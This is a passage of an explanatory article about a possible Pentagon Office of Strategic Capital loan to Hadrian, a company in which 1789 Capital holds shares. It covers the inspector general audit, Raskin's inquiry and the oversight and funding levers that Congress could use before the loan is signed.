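The loan probably falls outside the audit for now, because the auditors are sampling awards and the Pentagon has not awarded it. They are more likely to choose Hadrian's Navy contract, worth up to $900 million. If the Pentagon signed the loan during the audit, it could be the largest award available to the auditors, who are looking for large ones. Moring could also widen the audit. When his office announced a different audit in March, it said that it might revise the objective as the work proceeded (DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Processes for Developing Contract Requirements Packages* (2026)).

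The March audit also gives a rough idea of the timing. One part of it, on contracts at the Defense Health Agency, produced results on 4 September, about six months after the announcement, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's list of reports. At that speed, the first results of the new audit would arrive in late May 2027. That estimate rests on one example from one agency, and an audit of every service will probably take longer.

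Moring can subpoena company records, recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department, but he can't cancel a loan. The president can remove him. Trump dismissed an earlier Pentagon inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025.

An Inspector General's inquiry from Trump's first term is a discouraging precedent. In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft over Amazon for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon alleged that Trump had interfered. The administration claimed a "presidential communications privilege", and Pentagon lawyers then told officials not to discuss any conversations with the White House. Federal News Network reported that the Inspector General at the time therefore could not reach a definitive conclusion about White House influence. The Inspector General did conclude that any conversations with the White House did not appear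 to have influenced the officials who made the final choice.

An audit of the Hadrian loan could run into the same obstacle. A similar finding about the Pentagon staff who assess the loan would be less reassuring, because they can write down their doubts but don't make the decision. The director of the Office of Strategic Capital does, so the auditors would have to find out who had spoken to him.

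### Raskin's inquiry

Raskin opened his investigation of 1789 Capital in August 2026. On 23 November he wrote to Hadrian, the vape maker Juul Labs, the prediction market Polymarket and the online gun seller GrabAGun. He asked each for two years of communications with 1789 and other documents, according to Swenson.

ProPublica's article on the loan appeared a day later, and published accounts of the letter do not mention the loan. Raskin complained that Hadrian won nearly $1 billion in military contracts after 1789 invested in it. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' announcement, *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026), also refers to $1 billion in taxpayers' money.

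Raskin's request could still turn up evidence about the loan. It covers two years of messages, going back to November 2024, when Trump Jr. joined 1789. If Hadrian told the firm that it was seeking a Pentagon loan, the messages should show when, and whether this was before the firm bought more shares in August. They would be less useful for learning what Hadrian told the Pentagon. Raskin would also need to request records of those communications if his other document requests don't already cover them.

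1789 denies any wrongdoing. In September its lawyers told Raskin that it "welcomes legitimate congressional oversight" but would not be "held hostage to political gamesmanship". After the November letters, its attorney, Bill Burck, called Raskin's claims "personal attacks untethered to actual evidence". He also said that the September letter had explained what Raskin got wrong and that Raskin had never replied to it. Raskin could publish that letter and respond to it point by point.

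Juul said it intended to cooperate, and GrabAGun called the allegations baseless. Hadrian did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. As a member of the minority, Raskin can't compel Hadrian to answer him until January.

Hadrian also has a new reason to be careful about what it tells Congress. On 20 November, the day of the audit announcement, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever officials decide is covered by executive privilege. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones, although the penalties are not automatic (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

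Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that the order forces contractors to choose between endangering their whole business now by answering Congress and risking being held in contempt later for refusing. Defying the order could cost Hadrian its Navy and Army contracts. Raskin calls the order "blatantly unlawful", and a court may eventually have to decide whether it is.

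However, the order may not protect the records Raskin has asked for. Executive privilege covers the government's own deliberations, so it seems unlikely to apply to an email between Hadrian and an investor about the price of shares. It would more plausibly cover Hadrian's messages to the Pentagon. Raskin could also demand the same emails from the investment firm 1789, which does not appear to be a federal contractor. The order concerns requests from Congress, so it gives Hadrian no obvious reason to refuse the Inspector General.

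### The lawmakers' letter about Vulcan

On 2 June 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Mazie Hirono and Representatives Jason Crow and Mike Levin wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. They wanted to know about the loan to Vulcan Elements, which a White House adviser, Peter Navarro, had reportedly requested. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), asks:

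- whether Navarro contacted the Pentagon, at whose direction and with what justification
- whether the president knew, and whether anyone at the White House reviewed the ethics of it first
- which other officials contacted the Pentagon about the loan
- what meetings, calls and correspondence White House officials had with 1789's employees or investors since the 2024 election
- what White House officials discussed with defense or commerce officials about any company in which 1789 or either of the president's elder sons had a stake.

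The letter doesn't name Hadrian, but the last request covers it because 1789 already owned shares in the company. A complete answer would have shown whether the White House had discussed Hadrian with the Pentagon before June.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 16 June. Wiles does not appear to have answered publicly. Navarro and a Pentagon spokesperson both responded to the allegations, but neither addressed who called whom. Navarro called the allegations a "Staggering level of hyperbole" and "More fake news" in a text message to ProPublica, but did not elaborate. The spokesperson said that no company gets preferential treatment.

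Senators Warren and Blumenthal had already written to the Pentagon in January. After it responded, they wrote in March that the department "appears to be oblivious to" the potential for corruption that the family's investments created. The administration has little reason to say more as long as the lawmakers cannot compel it to.

### What changes in January

Democratic committee leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, legal orders to produce documents or testify. Raskin is expected to chair House Judiciary. Garcia and Blumenthal, who both signed the August letter to Moring, are the senior Democrats on the House Oversight Committee and the Senate's main investigations subcommittee, according to Senator Warren's office. Warren will chair the Senate Banking Committee. Asked about making the president's sons testify, she told Raw Story, "that's what subpoenas were invented for" (*'What in the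 world?' Trump sons face big trouble*, 2026). She was talking about the family's cryptocurrency business, not Hadrian.

If Hadrian refused a subpoena, the House could vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Navarro went to prison for defying Congress after the Biden administration's Justice Department prosecuted him. Trump's Justice Department is very unlikely to prosecute a company for following his own executive order. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt case, so Hadrian could still be charged after Trump's term ends in January 2029. The House could also sue to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years.

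Hearings might get answers faster. The armed services committees oversee the Office of Strategic Capital and could ask its director, David Lorch, when Hadrian applied, what the staff advised and who else had contacted him. He could decline to discuss the White House, but he would find it harder to justify withholding the application date. None of this would stop the loan directly, but it might lead officials to reduce or drop it.

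Congress's control of funding is a stronger tool. Under the U.S. Code, the office can pay the cost of a loan only to the extent that Congress has "specifically provided in advance in appropriations Acts". Democrats could refuse the $20 billion that the Pentagon requested for the lending program in fiscal 2027 without needing Trump's signature, if the outgoing Congress has not already provided it. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, called for Congress to investigate and stop "crooked self-dealing" after the Vulcan story.

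But if Congress refused new money, the office could still spend what it already has. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that the $97.8 million the office received for fiscal 2026 remains available until spent. Refusal would therefore block the loan only if the loan's expected cost exceeded the office's remaining funds. This seems quite likely for a $15 billion loan to a young company, but the office and the White House budget office (OMB) estimate that cost themselves.

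Congress could also forbid the loan outright by adding a sentence to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defense spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version was still a draft in mid-November, according to the committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). If the outgoing Congress doesn't finish the bill, Democrats will have much more influence over it in January. They would probably still need some Republican support in the Senate, where most legislation takes 60 votes.

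The other candidate is the annual defense policy bill, which sets rules for the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the bill had passed the full House but only a committee in the Senate. The Senate committee's version would limit the Pentagon's purchases of equity stakes, create an oversight board and require briefings, as *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported in June. These provisions could affect whether the Pentagon took warrants in Hadrian, but they address ownership, not lending. As of 6 December, no provision that would restrict a loan like Hadrian's had come to light. Congress usually passes this bill in December, so Democrats may not get to write their own until late 2027.

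| Action | Who can take it | Could it stop the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspector General | No |
| Subpoenas and hearings | Committees in either house | Only by changing officials' minds |
| Refusing new money | Either house | Yes, if the office has too little left |
| A ban written into law | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house | Yes, if it passes before signing |
| Not renewing the lending power | Either house | Only if the loan is still unsigned in October 2028 |

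### Could the Pentagon sign first?

The lending law does not require the Pentagon to wait for the audit, Raskin or the new Congress. The office has until 30 days after it makes a loan to notify the defense committees, so it could sign on 31 December and tell them as late as 30 January. The law would also strongly protect a signed agreement against later challenges.

A final agreement by early January still seems unlikely. In late November, the Pentagon said the talks were in their early stages. Even the rushed review of the Vulcan loan produced only a conditional commitment, and Vulcan may have waited about a year or more for its money. A loan about 24 times as large, possibly involving several companies, should take longer. The Pentagon could more easily announce a conditional commitment before January.

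If the office did hurry, it would look as though it wanted to avoid scrutiny, but officials who believed in the factories might have feared that Democrats would block a good project because of one shareholder. The staff's written doubts would help distinguish between these motives. It would be a bad sign if the office signed the loan without answering them.

The public might get some warning of the loan, because OMB has to release borrowing authority before the office can make a binding loan, and it must publish these releases. OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account* shows a release of $820 million, the same amount as the office's loan to the drone maker Performance Drone Works, which brought the total to $4.13 billion. A $15 billion release would be easy to notice because it would more than quadruple that total.

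What Congress could do afterward depends on what the office had signed. Under a conditional commitment, Congress could pass a ban while Hadrian was still working to meet the conditions. A final agreement for the full $15 billion would be much harder to undo. The office would set aside the loan's whole expected cost at signing, so it would not need another vote to pay later installments, and Hadrian could sue for damages if Congress canceled the deal. If the office instead signed a separate loan for the first three factories, it might have to ask the new Congress for money to finance the other nine.
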